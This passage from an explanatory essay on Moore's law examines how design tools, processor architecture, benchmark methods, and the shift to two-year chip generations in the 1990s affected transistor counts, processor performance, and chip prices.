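| 80286 to Pentium (1993) | 134,000 to 3.1 million | 29 months |
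| 80286 to Pentium, without cache | 134,000 to about 2.3 million | 32 months |
| Pentium to Pentium 4 (2000) | 3.1 million to 42 million | 22 months |

The row without cache is an estimate. The 486 was the first of these processors to have cache on the chip. It had 8 kilobytes, and the Pentium had 16. At the usual six transistors per bit, the Pentium's cache used almost 800,000 transistors, a quarter of the total.

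Growth slowed after automatic layout arrived, and the slowdown is larger if we exclude the transistors that needed little design. The result depends somewhat on where we divide the record, but growth still slows if the second period starts at the 386, with doubling times of 24 months before and 27 months after.

The faster growth after 1993 may reflect larger caches rather than a delayed benefit of the tools. Tuomi attributes most of the Pentium 4's transistors to cache. If he is right, fewer than 21 million were left for everything else, and the transistor count without cache doubled no faster than about every 30 months between 1982 and 2000.

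### Processors fall further behind memory

Memory chips help show what factories could do when design was not a constraint. Intel introduced its 64-kilobit DRAM in 1979, and an industry roadmap reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) lists 16 megabits as the standard for 1992. Capacity therefore doubled eight times in 13 years, or once every 19 or 20 months. Processors took 27 months per doubling between the 8086 of 1978 and the Pentium of 1993.

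A new DRAM had a little over twice as many transistors as a new processor in the late 1970s, and more than five times as many in the early 1990s. If design tools had removed a bottleneck that affected only processors, processors should have caught up. The dates are uncertain, but a two-year error in the date of the 16-megabit chip would raise memory's doubling time to only 22 or 23 months.

Design may not explain the whole gap. A memory cell has short, regular wiring, but the parts of a processor have to exchange signals across the chip. Better software can reduce the space those wires take up but not eliminate it. Memory makers also had good reason to quadruple capacity about every three years, because customers could use as much memory as they could afford. A larger processor is worth making only if the extra transistors do something useful, which was the problem Moore raised in 1979.

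### The design productivity gap

In the mid-1990s the industry warned again about design. William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, presented a chart of what the industry called the design productivity crisis. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) reports that chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year while designers' output grew by about 20%. At those rates, the labour needed for each new chip would rise by a third every year, or 18-fold in a decade.

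The sources disagree about how fast chip complexity grew. Foster notes in *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?* that growth of 58% a year is simply a doubling every 18 months. Foster's later *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) gives SEMATECH's figures as 40% for complexity and 20% for designers' output. Either complexity rate may be too high for the chips that needed the most design work. Memory quadrupled every three years, or 59% a year, but the roadmap reprinted by the National Research Council expected logic gates per chip to rise from 300,000 in 1992 to 20 million in 2007, or 32% a year. If designers' output grew by 20% a year, labour per chip would then rise by only 10% a year, or less than threefold in a decade.

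Designers' output also began to rise faster. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated the effect of each major improvement for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast. ITRS's *Design* (2001) gives the results in gates per designer per year.

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer-year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
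| 1993 | Placement and routing done in-house | 5,550 | 1.4-fold |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who take a block through many stages of design | 9,090 | 1.6-fold |
| 1997 | Reuse of small circuit blocks | 40,000 | 4.4-fold |
| 1999 | Reuse of large circuit blocks | 56,000 | 1.4-fold |
| 2001 | Tools integrated from logic synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 1.6-fold |

Output grew by 18% a year from 1990 to 1995, close to SEMATECH's figure, and by 47% a year from 1995 to 2001. SEMATECH's warning fitted the recent past but came just before the largest improvement, which was reuse. Instead of designing every part of a chip, companies began to reuse blocks from earlier projects or buy them from other firms.

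Altogether, output rose 23-fold in 11 years. Reuse accounts for a factor of 6.2, the two software improvements for a factor of 2.3, and the change in engineers' roles for a factor of 1.6. Reuse is a design idea, but it depends partly on software. Engineers can adapt a block written in a hardware description language to a new factory by running it through a synthesis program again, while a hand-drawn block would have to be redrawn.

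These figures are much less exact than they look. Gartner/Dataquest gives a 38.9% gain for both the 1993 and 1999 improvements, and a 63.6% gain for both 1995 and 2001. Separate measurements of unrelated changes are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percent, so these are probably rough judgements. A Japanese industry group put output in 1999 at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, 6 and 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure. The consultant Ron Collett also concluded from 1,200 chip projects that reuse took more work than companies had expected (Pele, 2007, *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated*).

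ITRS used the same estimates to calculate that a chip for a handheld organiser, which cost about $15 million to design in 2001, would have cost $342 million without the improvements made since 1993. The model multiplies the number of designers by the cost of each, so it turns a 23-fold gain in output into a 23-fold gap in cost, and the gap is not separate evidence of a saving. Rather than pay $342 million, a company would have made a simpler chip or put more of the functions into software.

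Foster argues that the industry never felt the gap. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* agrees and credits better automation and a market in reusable blocks. Both views come from firms that sell design software, since Foster was chief verification scientist at Mentor Graphics, which Siemens later bought. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* (2017) also includes a chart in which design productivity has risen 100,000-fold since 1985. But the chart compares the number of engineers with the number of transistors made worldwide, so making more copies of an existing memory chip would raise productivity by this measure without any new design work.

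Some of the work also moved to verification engineers, who check that a design does what it should. According to ITRS, they outnumbered designers two to one on processor teams by 2001. In the surveys Foster presents, the number of designers on a project grew slowly between 2007 and 2016, while demand for verification engineers grew much faster. By 2016, verification took up 55% of the average project's time, and 69% of projects finished late. Automation and reuse had made chips easier to put together, but engineers still had to prove that all the parts worked in combination.

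### Keeping pace or speeding up

The people who introduced these tools mostly described them as a way to keep up. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought only new tools would make this possible. They write that Intel could not have kept hiring designers as fast as transistor counts grew.

The tools may still have helped despite the slower growth after 1982, since processors might have fallen even further behind memory if design methods had stayed as they were. They would then have prevented a larger slowdown without pushing growth above its earlier rate.

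Intel's designers had a feedback loop that could have produced continuing acceleration. They were eager to design the 486 on computers that used the 386, and the Pentium on computers that used the 486. In the 1990s Intel also linked its engineers' workstations around the world, so that simulations could run on machines whose users had gone home. Gelsinger and colleagues say that this extra computing power made designers much more productive. But the difficulty of verifying a processor grew faster than the processor itself, and simulation for verification came to use more than 80% of the design teams' computing. Much of the benefit of faster computers therefore went into checking more complicated chips.

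When designers fell behind, companies could also keep transistor counts rising by filling the spare space on a chip with memory. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) modelled a chip of fixed size on which designers' output rose by only 42% with each chip generation. It estimated that output would have to double each generation instead for designers to be free to choose how much logic to include. Because memory can keep total transistor counts on trend while design falls behind, those counts are a poor guide to how much the design tools helped.

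Direct tests of the tools are rare. Kahng, Lee and Li (2016), in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, write that nobody yet knows how to measure design software's share of the progress in finished products. They ran the same three small designs through successive versions of a leading layout program. On one manufacturing process, the 2010 version produced chips with 13% more wiring and 9% higher power consumption than the 2015 version. These gains are useful but small for five years in an industry used to doublings. They also report that density in leading processors had risen only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007, although manufacturing allowed it to double, which suggests that a design gap had opened after all.

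The tools might still have made processors faster, even if the number of transistors grew no faster. Once software handled the control logic, Intel's circuit designers could concentrate on the parts that determined the processor's speed. The 486 was also a more radical redesign than the 386, with a full pipeline that worked on several instructions at once.

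## Faster growth in single-processor performance, 1986–2003

Growth in processor speed accelerated between 1986 and 2003, although growth in transistor counts did not. *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, puts growth in the speed of a single processor at about 25% a year until the mid-1980s and about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. The doubling time fell from 3.1 years to 1.7. The fastest processors became about 1,200 times as fast over those 17 years, while the old rate would have made them only 44 times as fast. This is the clearest acceleration in the history of Moore's law, but its size depends on which computers are used to estimate the earlier growth rate.

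### How large the jump was

The textbook's figures have changed several times. They appear in the opening chapter, which was titled *Fundamentals of Computer Design* in the third edition (about 2002) and *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* in the fifth (2012), sixth (2019) and seventh. Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis published the seventh edition in November 2025.

| Edition | Growth per year, before and after | Doubling time, before and after |
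|---|---|---|
| Third (about 2002) | 35%, then 58% | 2.3 years, then 1.5 |
| Fifth (2012) | 25%, then 52% | 3.1 years, then 1.7 |
| Sixth (2019) | 22%, then 52% | 3.5 years, then 1.7 |
| Seventh (2025) | 25%, then 52% | 3.1 years, then 1.7 |

The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth rates and differ slightly from those in the seventh edition. For the first period, the seventh edition gives a doubling time of 3.5 years, which matches the sixth edition's annual growth rate of 22% but not the seventh's own rate of 25%. For the second period, it gives 2 years in one place and 1.5 in another.

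The editions give different growth rates for the first period partly because they cover different computers. The third edition gives 35% a year for early microprocessors, which fit a whole processor on one chip. Mainframes and minicomputers, whose processors were spread over many chips, improved by 25 to 30% a year in the 1970s. The later editions start with minicomputers and then switch to microprocessors, so their jump from 25% to 52% combines that switch with faster improvement in microprocessors. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 25% to 35% is about two-fifths of the jump. The seventh edition now lists both the switch to microprocessors and better designs as causes of the faster growth.

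The 25% figure also rests on little data, because the chart in the fifth edition has only three machines before 1987, all minicomputers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The VAX 8700 of 1986 was five times as fast as the VAX-11/780 of 1978, or average growth of 22% a year. But the VAX-11/785 of 1984 was only 1.5 times as fast as the 1978 machine, so most of the gain came in the last two years. If DEC had released the 8700 two years later, the same calculation would give 17%.

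Intel's processors are a better guide because they were microprocessors throughout. Gwennap (1995), in *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, plotted them by the date Intel first shipped them in volume. Their performance rose about 40% a year from the 8088 of 1979 to the 486 of 1989, and about 50% a year after that. The doubling time fell from 25 months to 21, a much smaller change than in the textbook. The leading processors of a new type, described below, improved a steady 55% a year from their introduction in 1986.

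All of these figures describe the fastest chips of their time. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) instead fitted trends to the available SPEC results for desktop-class computers, and found growth of only 26% a year on both the 1992 and 1995 versions of the benchmark. That nearly matches the textbook's rate for the years before 1986, but it doesn't show that growth never accelerated for ordinary computers, because the earlier rate comes from a few leading minicomputers and there is no matching average for ordinary machines of that time. The 26% figure also depends on which models manufacturers chose to test, and cheap, slow models would lower it.

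### Joining one benchmark to the next

No single benchmark covers the whole period. SPEC issued new versions in 1992, 1995, 2000 and 2006, and a computer gets a different score on each. To join two versions, analysts take the computers that manufacturers tested on both and divide each one's new score by its old one. They then multiply other old scores by the average of these ratios to estimate scores on the new version. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) used the geometric mean of the ratios in *CPU DB*, which describes a Stanford database of 790 processors. Suppose two computers scored 100 and 200 on the old version and 10 and 22 on the new one. The ratios are 0.10 and 0.11, so the conversion factor is about 0.105, and an older computer that scored 50 gets an estimated score of 5.2.

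Errors in these factors multiply, but over 17 years they have little effect on the annual growth rate. If each of the four conversions between 1989 and 2006 had overstated the speed of newer computers by 10%, the last score would be 46% too high. True growth would then have been 49% a year instead of 52%.

A more basic problem is that the test programs keep changing. SPEC used 82 programs between 1989 and 2017, and only six of them lasted for three or more versions, by the sixth edition's count. Even those six often changed between versions or ran on larger inputs. A conversion factor works well only if a computer that is twice as fast as another on the old programs is also about twice as fast on the new ones. Conversion is even less reliable for computers older than SPEC. Gwennap had to use Dhrystone, a small artificial test program, to place the 8088 and the 80286 on his chart.

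Part of the growth in SPEC scores came from compilers. Gwennap estimated that better compilers added another 5 to 10% a year to the 50% growth in Intel's chips. He also notes that Intel used a change in SPEC's rules to raise its ratings by about 12%. Danowitz and colleagues describe a later and more extreme case, an 18-fold rise in the score on one program, Libquantum, on the same Intel hardware. Most of Libquantum's work takes place in a single loop, which compiler writers found a way to optimise. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on 12 programs, so this change alone would have raised it by 27%.

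Some of this improvement is real, because compilers speed up customers' programs too. But manufacturers also tune their systems for the tests, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) treats SPEC results since 1985 as rough approximations. Compilers alone can't explain the acceleration. If we remove compiler gains of 5 to 10% a year from the textbook's 52%, growth was still between 38 and 45%, well above the minicomputers' 25% but, at the low end, barely above the early microprocessors' 35%.

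### Why processors got faster

A program's running time is the number of instructions it executes times the average number of clock cycles per instruction times the length of a cycle. In the 1980s designers found that they could sharply reduce both the cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle if they accepted a small increase in the number of instructions.

Processors of the 1970s had large sets of complicated instructions, which suited programmers who wrote out each machine instruction themselves in assembly language. Many of these processors carried out an instruction by running a small internal program, called microcode, over several cycles. Once compilers began choosing the instructions, few of the complicated ones were worth having. Measurements on DEC's VAX showed that 20% of its instructions took up 60% of the microcode but accounted for only 0.2% of the running time.

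Designers of reduced instruction set computers (RISC) left such instructions out. A RISC processor has simple instructions that the hardware can execute directly, and it uses the space saved on microcode for a cache. DEC's engineers later found that the VAX executed about 25% fewer instructions per program, but each took five to six times as many cycles, so a RISC processor made with similar technology was about four times as fast.

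Simple instructions are also easier to pipeline. A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it, execute it and store the result. A pipelined processor works like an assembly line, starting the next instruction before it finishes the current one. It fetches one instruction while it decodes the one before and executes the one before that. Each instruction still takes four steps, but the processor can finish one in every cycle. Complicated instructions take varying numbers of steps, so they delay the instructions behind them.

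The next advance was to execute several instructions in the same cycle. A processor can add two pairs of numbers at once if neither sum depends on the other. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* traces these changes through Intel's products. The 386 had a simple pipeline, and the 486 added a cache. The Pentium could start two instructions at once, and the Pentium Pro of 1995 could start three. The Pentium Pro could also execute instructions out of order, so one delayed instruction didn't hold up others that were ready to run.

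Caches became more important as processors grew faster relative to main memory. At clock rates of a few tens of megahertz, a memory chip could deliver data within a few cycles, but at a few gigahertz the processor had to wait more than 100 cycles. Caches avoided many of these waits by storing recently used data and instructions, which programs tend to need again soon.

Better compilers supported all of these changes. They built complicated operations from simple instructions and kept frequently used values in registers, the small storage locations inside the processor, so that programs accessed memory less often.

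Clock rates rose partly because smaller transistors switch faster and partly because processors did less work in each cycle. Designers split pipeline stages into shorter ones, which finish sooner and so let the clock run faster. In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues (2000) measured cycles in gate delays, the time a basic logic gate takes to switch. Intel's processors went from 53 gate delays per cycle in 1992 to 15 in 2000. Faster transistors and deeper pipelines each raised clock rates by roughly 15 to 20% a year.

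The RISC instruction set itself produced something closer to a one-time gain than a lasting increase in the growth rate. In Gwennap's data, the first commercial RISC processor was only about 35% faster than a 386 of the time. By 1989 the best RISC processor was 2.2 times as fast as the first 486, but the gap then stayed at roughly a factor of two. Intel kept its old instruction set and began translating each instruction into simpler ones inside the processor, which let it use the same techniques as its rivals. By 2000 an Intel processor led the textbook's chart. Growth continued at 50% or more because designers kept adding deeper pipelines, larger caches and more parallel execution, which worked with either kind of instruction set.

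### How much came from each source

Judging roughly from the machines on the textbook's chart, most of the growth in performance came from faster clocks. The VAX 8700 ran at 22 MHz and the Intel processor that led in 2003 ran at 3,200 MHz, a 145-fold increase. Performance rose about 1,200-fold, so the newer processor did about eight times as much work per cycle. Faster clocks also account for most of the acceleration after 1986. According to the sixth edition, clock rates grew by less than 15% a year before 1986 and almost 40% a year afterwards. Together with its performance figures, these rates imply that work per cycle grew by about 6% a year before 1986 and 9% after.

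Faster transistors explain only part of the rise in clock rates. Danowitz and colleagues report that clock rates rose about 200-fold from the 386 to the Pentium 4, while the smallest features shrank 16-fold. A transistor's switching time is roughly proportional to its length, so faster transistors alone would have made clocks about 16 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 12 came from faster circuits and from doing less in each cycle, with the work divided into more pipeline stages. The 386 had two stages, and the last version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. With faster transistors alone, clock rates in 2012 would have been only about 500 MHz.

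Danowitz and colleagues separated the contributions of manufacturing and design to overall performance by estimating how fast each processor would have been if built with a different generation of transistors. They scaled its clock rate by the change in gate speed, and assumed that its cache would grow fourfold for every doubling of the clock rate, so that it would spend the same share of its time waiting for memory. By their estimate, manufacturing and design contributed almost equally to the gains since the 386. The design half includes better compilers, because the method can't separate the effects of better processors from those of better software.

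The equal split probably makes design look more independent of manufacturing than it was. Executing three instructions at once takes far more transistors than executing them one at a time, and better manufacturing provided those transistors. In the same data, doubling the number of transistors made a processor about 29% faster at a fixed gate speed. Designers had to find ways to turn the extra transistors into speed, but most of their ideas would have been unusable without them.

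The textbook divides the credit differently, by estimating how fast processors would have become with better technology alone. According to the fifth edition, the best microprocessors by 2003 were about 25 times as fast as they would have been with growth of 25% a year, or 7.5 times as fast as with growth of 35%. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Gwennap thought in 1995 that higher clock rates and larger caches would speed up existing designs by about 40% a year. At that rate, new designs would account for much less of the improvement.

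| Assumed growth from technology alone | Extra gain by 2003, if actual growth was 52% |
|---|---|
| 22% a year | 42-fold |
| 25% a year | 28-fold |
| 35% a year | 7.5-fold |
| 40% a year | 4-fold |

The sixth edition lowered the first rate to 22% but still gives the extra gain as 25-fold, although the lower rate implies 42-fold. Even the 35% may be too high as a measure of technology alone. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, estimates that the move from 8-bit to 64-bit processors, which handle more digits at once, made processors about four times as fast. Intel had reached 32 bits with the 386 in 1985, so microprocessors got most of this gain before the acceleration began.

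### Did better tools cause the jump?

The best argument that design tools contributed to the faster growth is that computers changed how engineers chose a design. The third edition places "a quantitative approach to computer design and analysis" at the centre of the revolution. Earlier designers had relied more on experience and intuition. With the new approach, engineers ran real programs on existing computers and recorded which instructions the programs used and how often they needed data from memory. They then simulated a proposed processor in software, ran the same programs on the simulation, and compared the results with those for other designs. Engineers could thus judge whether a larger cache was worth its cost without building either version.

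This method could have created a feedback loop, because a faster computer can simulate more designs in a week. Small teams also did well at first. In 1982 and 1983, a few graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford built RISC processors that were arguably better than anything the industry could make. Their teams were far smaller than those on commercial projects, so greater effort can't explain their success.

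Measurement clearly helped these teams by showing them which instructions to leave out. But many of the ideas they and their successors used were older. IBM had sold a mainframe with a cache in the late 1960s, and Control Data's 6600 of 1964 could work on several instructions at once. By the 1980s, manufacturers could fit a full 32-bit processor and its caches on one chip, so microprocessor designers could draw on two decades of mainframe ideas, much as the chip designers of the 1960s had been able to fill empty space. Hennessy and Patterson, who aren't neutral because they led the Stanford and Berkeley projects, attribute the faster growth to "more advanced architectural and organizational ideas". Their estimate for technology alone already includes improved circuit design, so the 7.5-fold gain beyond it reflects ideas about how to organise a processor.

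Changes in the market also made it possible to sell the new designs. A program in assembly language works only on the type of processor it was written for, so customers who switched had to rewrite their software. By the 1980s most programmers used higher-level languages, and a new compiler could translate their programs for a new processor. Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers could adapt to their machines, saved each of them from writing its own. Companies could now enter the market with an incompatible processor and win on speed. MIPS, Hewlett-Packard and Sun repeatedly overtook one another in the first years of RISC, and DEC took the lead in 1992. This competition would have pushed designers to work faster whatever tools they had.

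The timing of the acceleration fits measurement and simulation better than automated design. The first RISC systems went on sale in 1986, three years before the 486 brought logic synthesis into Intel's main processor line. Engineers were already measuring programs and simulating processors by 1986. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, which spread the method, did not appear until around 1990, so it can't have started the acceleration, though it may have helped other companies keep up.

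Comparing processors with memory also suggests that design contributed to the faster growth. Processor speed accelerated, while memory speed fell so far behind that designers needed ever larger caches. The comparison isn't quite fair, because memory makers were mainly trying to increase capacity rather than speed. It also can't separate the effects of design tools from those of design ideas, because both would have helped processors more than memory.

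After the first RISC processors appeared, the evidence on effort gives much less support to the idea that better design tools explain the faster growth. AMD and Intel eventually used design teams of 500 people to catch up with RISC. When the annual growth in performance of Intel's processors rose from 40% to 50%, Gwennap thought the likely reason was greater investment in new designs and factories. The tools may have made each engineer more productive, but companies were also paying for many more engineers.

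Growth also slowed after 1996, when a feedback loop should have made it speed up again as engineers' computers improved. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) found that SPEC integer performance grew by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 1996 but by only 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. The fifth edition's chart has a single line for growth of 52% a year, but its data show 58% a year from 1986 to 1996 and 44% from then until 2003. The best computers of 1996 were almost 100 times as fast as those of 1986, so engineers could run far more simulations, yet they improved processors more slowly than before.

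Growth slowed because designers were running out of ways to do more in each cycle. In ordinary programs, most instructions need the results of others, so usually no more than four to eight can run at once. According to *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution*, the Pentium Pro already used most of that parallelism. As clocks sped up, processors also spent more cycles waiting for memory. Intel compensated by raising clock rates much faster, from 300 MHz in 1997 to 3,060 MHz in 2002. Manufacturers also began introducing new chip generations more often in these years, which gave them faster transistors sooner.

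Engineers could still use simulation to find the best available design, but they could not use it to create parallelism that programs lacked. In 2000 Agarwal and colleagues simulated how conventional processors would perform as chips shrank from 250 to 35 nanometres. They tried different clock rates, pipeline depths and cache sizes, but no combination improved performance by more than 12.5% a year, because signals would need more and more cycles to cross the chip.

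## The move from three-year to two-year chip generations in the 1990s

Chipmakers moved to a new chip generation about every three years from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and about every two years after that. Each generation roughly halves the area of a transistor, so the shorter cycle should have made transistors cheaper more quickly. Economists soon linked the faster pace to the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. The change happened in factories, so circuit-design software is unlikely to explain it. If faster computers helped, they did so mainly by modelling the manufacturing process.

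### How a new generation cuts costs

Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of making a transistor as the product of two quantities:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation halves the area of a transistor, which also halves its cost if the processing cost per unit area stays the same. With a new generation every three years, the cost after one year is (1/2)^(1/3), or 79%, of what it was, so it falls by 21% a year. With one every two years, it is (1/2)^(1/2), or 71%, a fall of 29% a year. After ten years, a transistor's cost is about a tenth of the original on the three-year cycle and about a thirtieth on the two-year cycle.

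Each chip generation needs more expensive equipment, so processing costs rise unless manufacturers offset the increase. From 1983 to 1998 the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year, and it would have risen faster if manufacturers had not occasionally switched to larger wafers. Many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more silicon. The move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, around 2002, gave each wafer 2.25 times the area. Flamm reproduces an Intel chart in which each switch "resets" the cost per area to a lower level.

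The 5.5% figure counts all silicon, including chips that don't work. William Spencer of the SEMATECH consortium said in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that better yields had long added 4 to 5% a year to productivity. Together, these figures suggest that the cost of working silicon rose only about 1% a year. But yields had passed 90% by then, so further improvements could not offset rising costs for much longer.

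DRAM makers could beat the basic rate because they also found ways to waste less space. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, calculated that they typically fit 2.86 times as many bits into the same area with each generation, instead of twice as many. That cuts the cost per bit by 30% a year on a three-year cycle. On a two-year cycle, it falls 41% a year if designers save as much space in two years as they used to in three, and 37% if they save it at the old yearly rate.

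### When the cycle changed

Manufacturers reached features of 350 nanometres in 1995, and the industry's roadmap forecast 250 nanometres for 1998. That generation arrived in 1997, and 180 nanometres followed in 1999. The roadmap at first dated the two-year cycle from 1995, but editions after 2004 moved the start to 1998. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, argue that it began in the mid-1990s.

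Chip prices began to fall faster in 1994 and 1995. If the two-year cycle began only in 1998, something else must have caused the first three years of faster price declines.

Aizcorbe and colleagues checked the roadmap against the year a manufacturer first used each new lithography process for volume production. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer. The table shows how long features took to shrink by 30%, the classic step for one generation, based on those dates.

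| Period | Smallest feature (nanometres) | Time to shrink by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1982 | 10,000 to 2,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1982–1993 | 2,000 to 600 | 3.3 years |
| 1993–1999 | 600 to 180 | 1.8 years |
| 1999–2005 | 180 to 65 | 2.1 years |

The dates are whole years, so small differences mean little, but the drop after 1993 is too large to come from rounding. The phrase "two-year cycle" is slightly misleading because more than half of the acceleration came from larger reductions in feature size. Before 1993, new processes already arrived every 2.4 years on average, but each shrank features by only about 25%. Afterwards, they arrived every two years and shrank features by 31%.

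Moore did not foresee the move to two-year generations. In a mid-1990s interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he still described the plan as "one generation every three years". He also cited a colleague's estimate that features would reach 50 nanometres in about 2017. Intel introduced its 45-nanometre generation in 2007, about ten years earlier.

### Faster price declines, and how much technology explains

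Memory prices fell much faster in the late 1990s than in the years just before. The declines below come from Flamm's 2020 paper, and the halving times are calculated from them.

| Period | Fall in DRAM prices per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | 45.5% | 14 months |
| 1980–1985 | 43.5% | 15 months |
| 1985–1990 | 24.7% | 29 months |
| 1990–1995 | 17.4% | 44 months |
| 1995–1999 | 46.4% | 13 months |

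Prices fell almost as fast from 1974 to 1985, when generations still took three years, as they did after the acceleration of the 1990s. A series that starts in 1990 leaves out that earlier period, which makes the acceleration look unprecedented. The decade in between was unusual for its slow price declines, which Flamm attributes partly to trade disputes between the United States and Europe on one side and Asian memory makers on the other.

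Microprocessor prices also began to fall faster. Aizcorbe and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell 30% a year in 1988–1994 and 63% a year in 1994–2001, so the halving time dropped from 23 months to 8. According to the American government's index, which Flamm reports, prices fell more slowly, by about 50% a year in 1995–1999. Both the 63% and 50% rates are well above the 29% a year that a two-year cycle produces by itself.

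Jorgenson (2001) nevertheless traced the faster decline in chip prices to the shorter cycle, which he thought resulted from growing competition between chipmakers. Cheaper chips made computers cheaper, and companies bought many more of them. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. In the late 1990s computer hardware added 0.46 percentage points a year to American economic growth, more than five times its earlier contribution. Using data through 2001, Oliner and Sichel also found that the use and production of information technology accounted for most of the acceleration in productivity.

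In symposium proceedings that the National Research Council published in 2004, Jorgenson estimated that the American economy would grow by about 3.5% a year if chip generations stayed at two years and about 2.9% if they went back to three. There is good evidence that cheaper computers raise growth, but weaker evidence that shorter chip generations made computers cheaper, because prices can fall without any improvement in technology.

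Memory prices, for example, were roughly flat from 1992 to 1995, according to Spencer, and chipmakers earned large profits. The industry then had too many factories, and prices collapsed between 1995 and 1996. Measurements that start and end at different points in this cycle give very different results. Flamm calculated that prices fell 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998, but they fell only 46% a year over the longer period in the table above, from early 1995 to late 1999.

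Aizcorbe and colleagues separated costs from profit margins using the accounts of Micron, an American memory maker. Micron's cost per transistor fell by 25% a year in 1990–1995 and by 45% a year in 1995–2001. Its markup, the ratio of price to average cost, rose by about 14% a year in the first period and fell by about 15% a year in the second. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute most of the faster price decline to the markup. But price is cost multiplied by markup, so it is fairer to compare the changes in their logarithms, and by that measure each accounts for about half.

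The cost savings at Micron were also larger than a shorter cycle can explain. A move from three years to two should speed up the fall in costs by 8 percentage points, or 11 with the usual savings of space, but Micron's sped up by 20. Flamm found that the number of bits per unit area in new DRAM chips grew more slowly after the supposed acceleration, at 37% a year in 1996–1999 compared with 42% in 1976–1994. He warned that his data might not cover the most advanced manufacturers. If his figures are right, memory prices fell faster for reasons mostly unrelated to the generation cycle.

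For microprocessors, by contrast, Intel's cost per transistor fell only slightly faster after 1994, by 35% a year until 2001 compared with 32% a year before. Smaller markups contributed a little to the faster fall in processor prices, although *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially. Most of the faster fall came from performance improvements in those years that a count of transistors misses, such as better processor designs and faster connections to memory, and from buyers' willingness to pay more for them. These improvements made each transistor more useful without making it cheaper to produce.

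### Why manufacturers sped up

Prices exaggerate the change, but the lithography dates show that it did happen. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) estimates how much of the faster growth in processor performance came from makers of chipmaking equipment and how much from Intel's designs. In its data, Intel introduced a new generation every 4.35 years on average up to 1989 and about every two years in 1990–2000. The paper estimates that equipment makers' rate of innovation rose by a factor of 2.13, while the performance Intel got from each improvement in equipment rose by a factor of only 1.24.

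Those factors multiply to 2.64, but the growth rate of performance rose only 1.79-fold. Pillai suggests that Intel's slow adoption of new equipment in the early years could explain the difference. A likelier reason is that he assumes features shrank by the same proportion in every generation, although they shrank more in Intel's early ones. Intel's features went from 10 micrometres to 1 between 1971 and 1989, shrinking 12% a year, and then to 0.18 by 1999, shrinking 16% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the rate of shrinkage rose 1.34-fold. Multiplying that by the factor of 1.24 for design gives 1.66, much closer to the actual figure. Equipment still contributed slightly more than design.

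Pillai does not settle why equipment improved faster. One possible cause is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987–1988, when the industry seemed to be in crisis (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). The companies together contributed $100 million a year, which the government matched. The National Academies put the government's total at about $850 million.

In the early 1960s chipmakers adapted their own equipment, but by the 1990s they bought most of it from outside suppliers, whose work had to be coordinated. A new generation needs lenses, masks, light-sensitive coatings and etching machines that all work at the new size, and one late supplier can delay everyone. The consortium used the roadmap to show each supplier what the others were aiming for and when. Flamm, who once worked as a consultant to SEMATECH, writes that the consortium sponsored the roadmap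 to speed up the cycle and so help American firms compete.

The roadmap's forecasts don't fit this account well. The 1992 and 1994 editions assumed three-year generations, so they can't have set a two-year target. Jorgenson told the National Research Council symposium that when the faster pace became obvious, the committee planned for one more two-year generation and then a return to three. It had to revise the plan when the industry stayed on the two-year pace. Spencer didn't claim that the consortium had a plan either. He told the National Research Council workshop that the reason for choosing two years was not obvious, except that a group of companies had discussed it and decided it was possible.

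SEMATECH also seems to have reduced its members' research spending. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that membership cut members' combined spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that members were sharing work they would otherwise have duplicated. Less duplication could have left the industry better prepared for a faster cycle, but their productivity results were much less informative, and the study is too early to test the move to two-year generations.

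Intel had its own reason to speed up, because it had to catch up with the memory makers. It had developed new manufacturing technology on DRAM until it stopped making DRAM in 1985. Flamm estimates that Intel was two years behind the memory makers in 1989 and three years behind in 1991. It then adopted new generations every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it caught up in 1997. This would explain why Intel's cost per transistor was already falling quickly before 1994.

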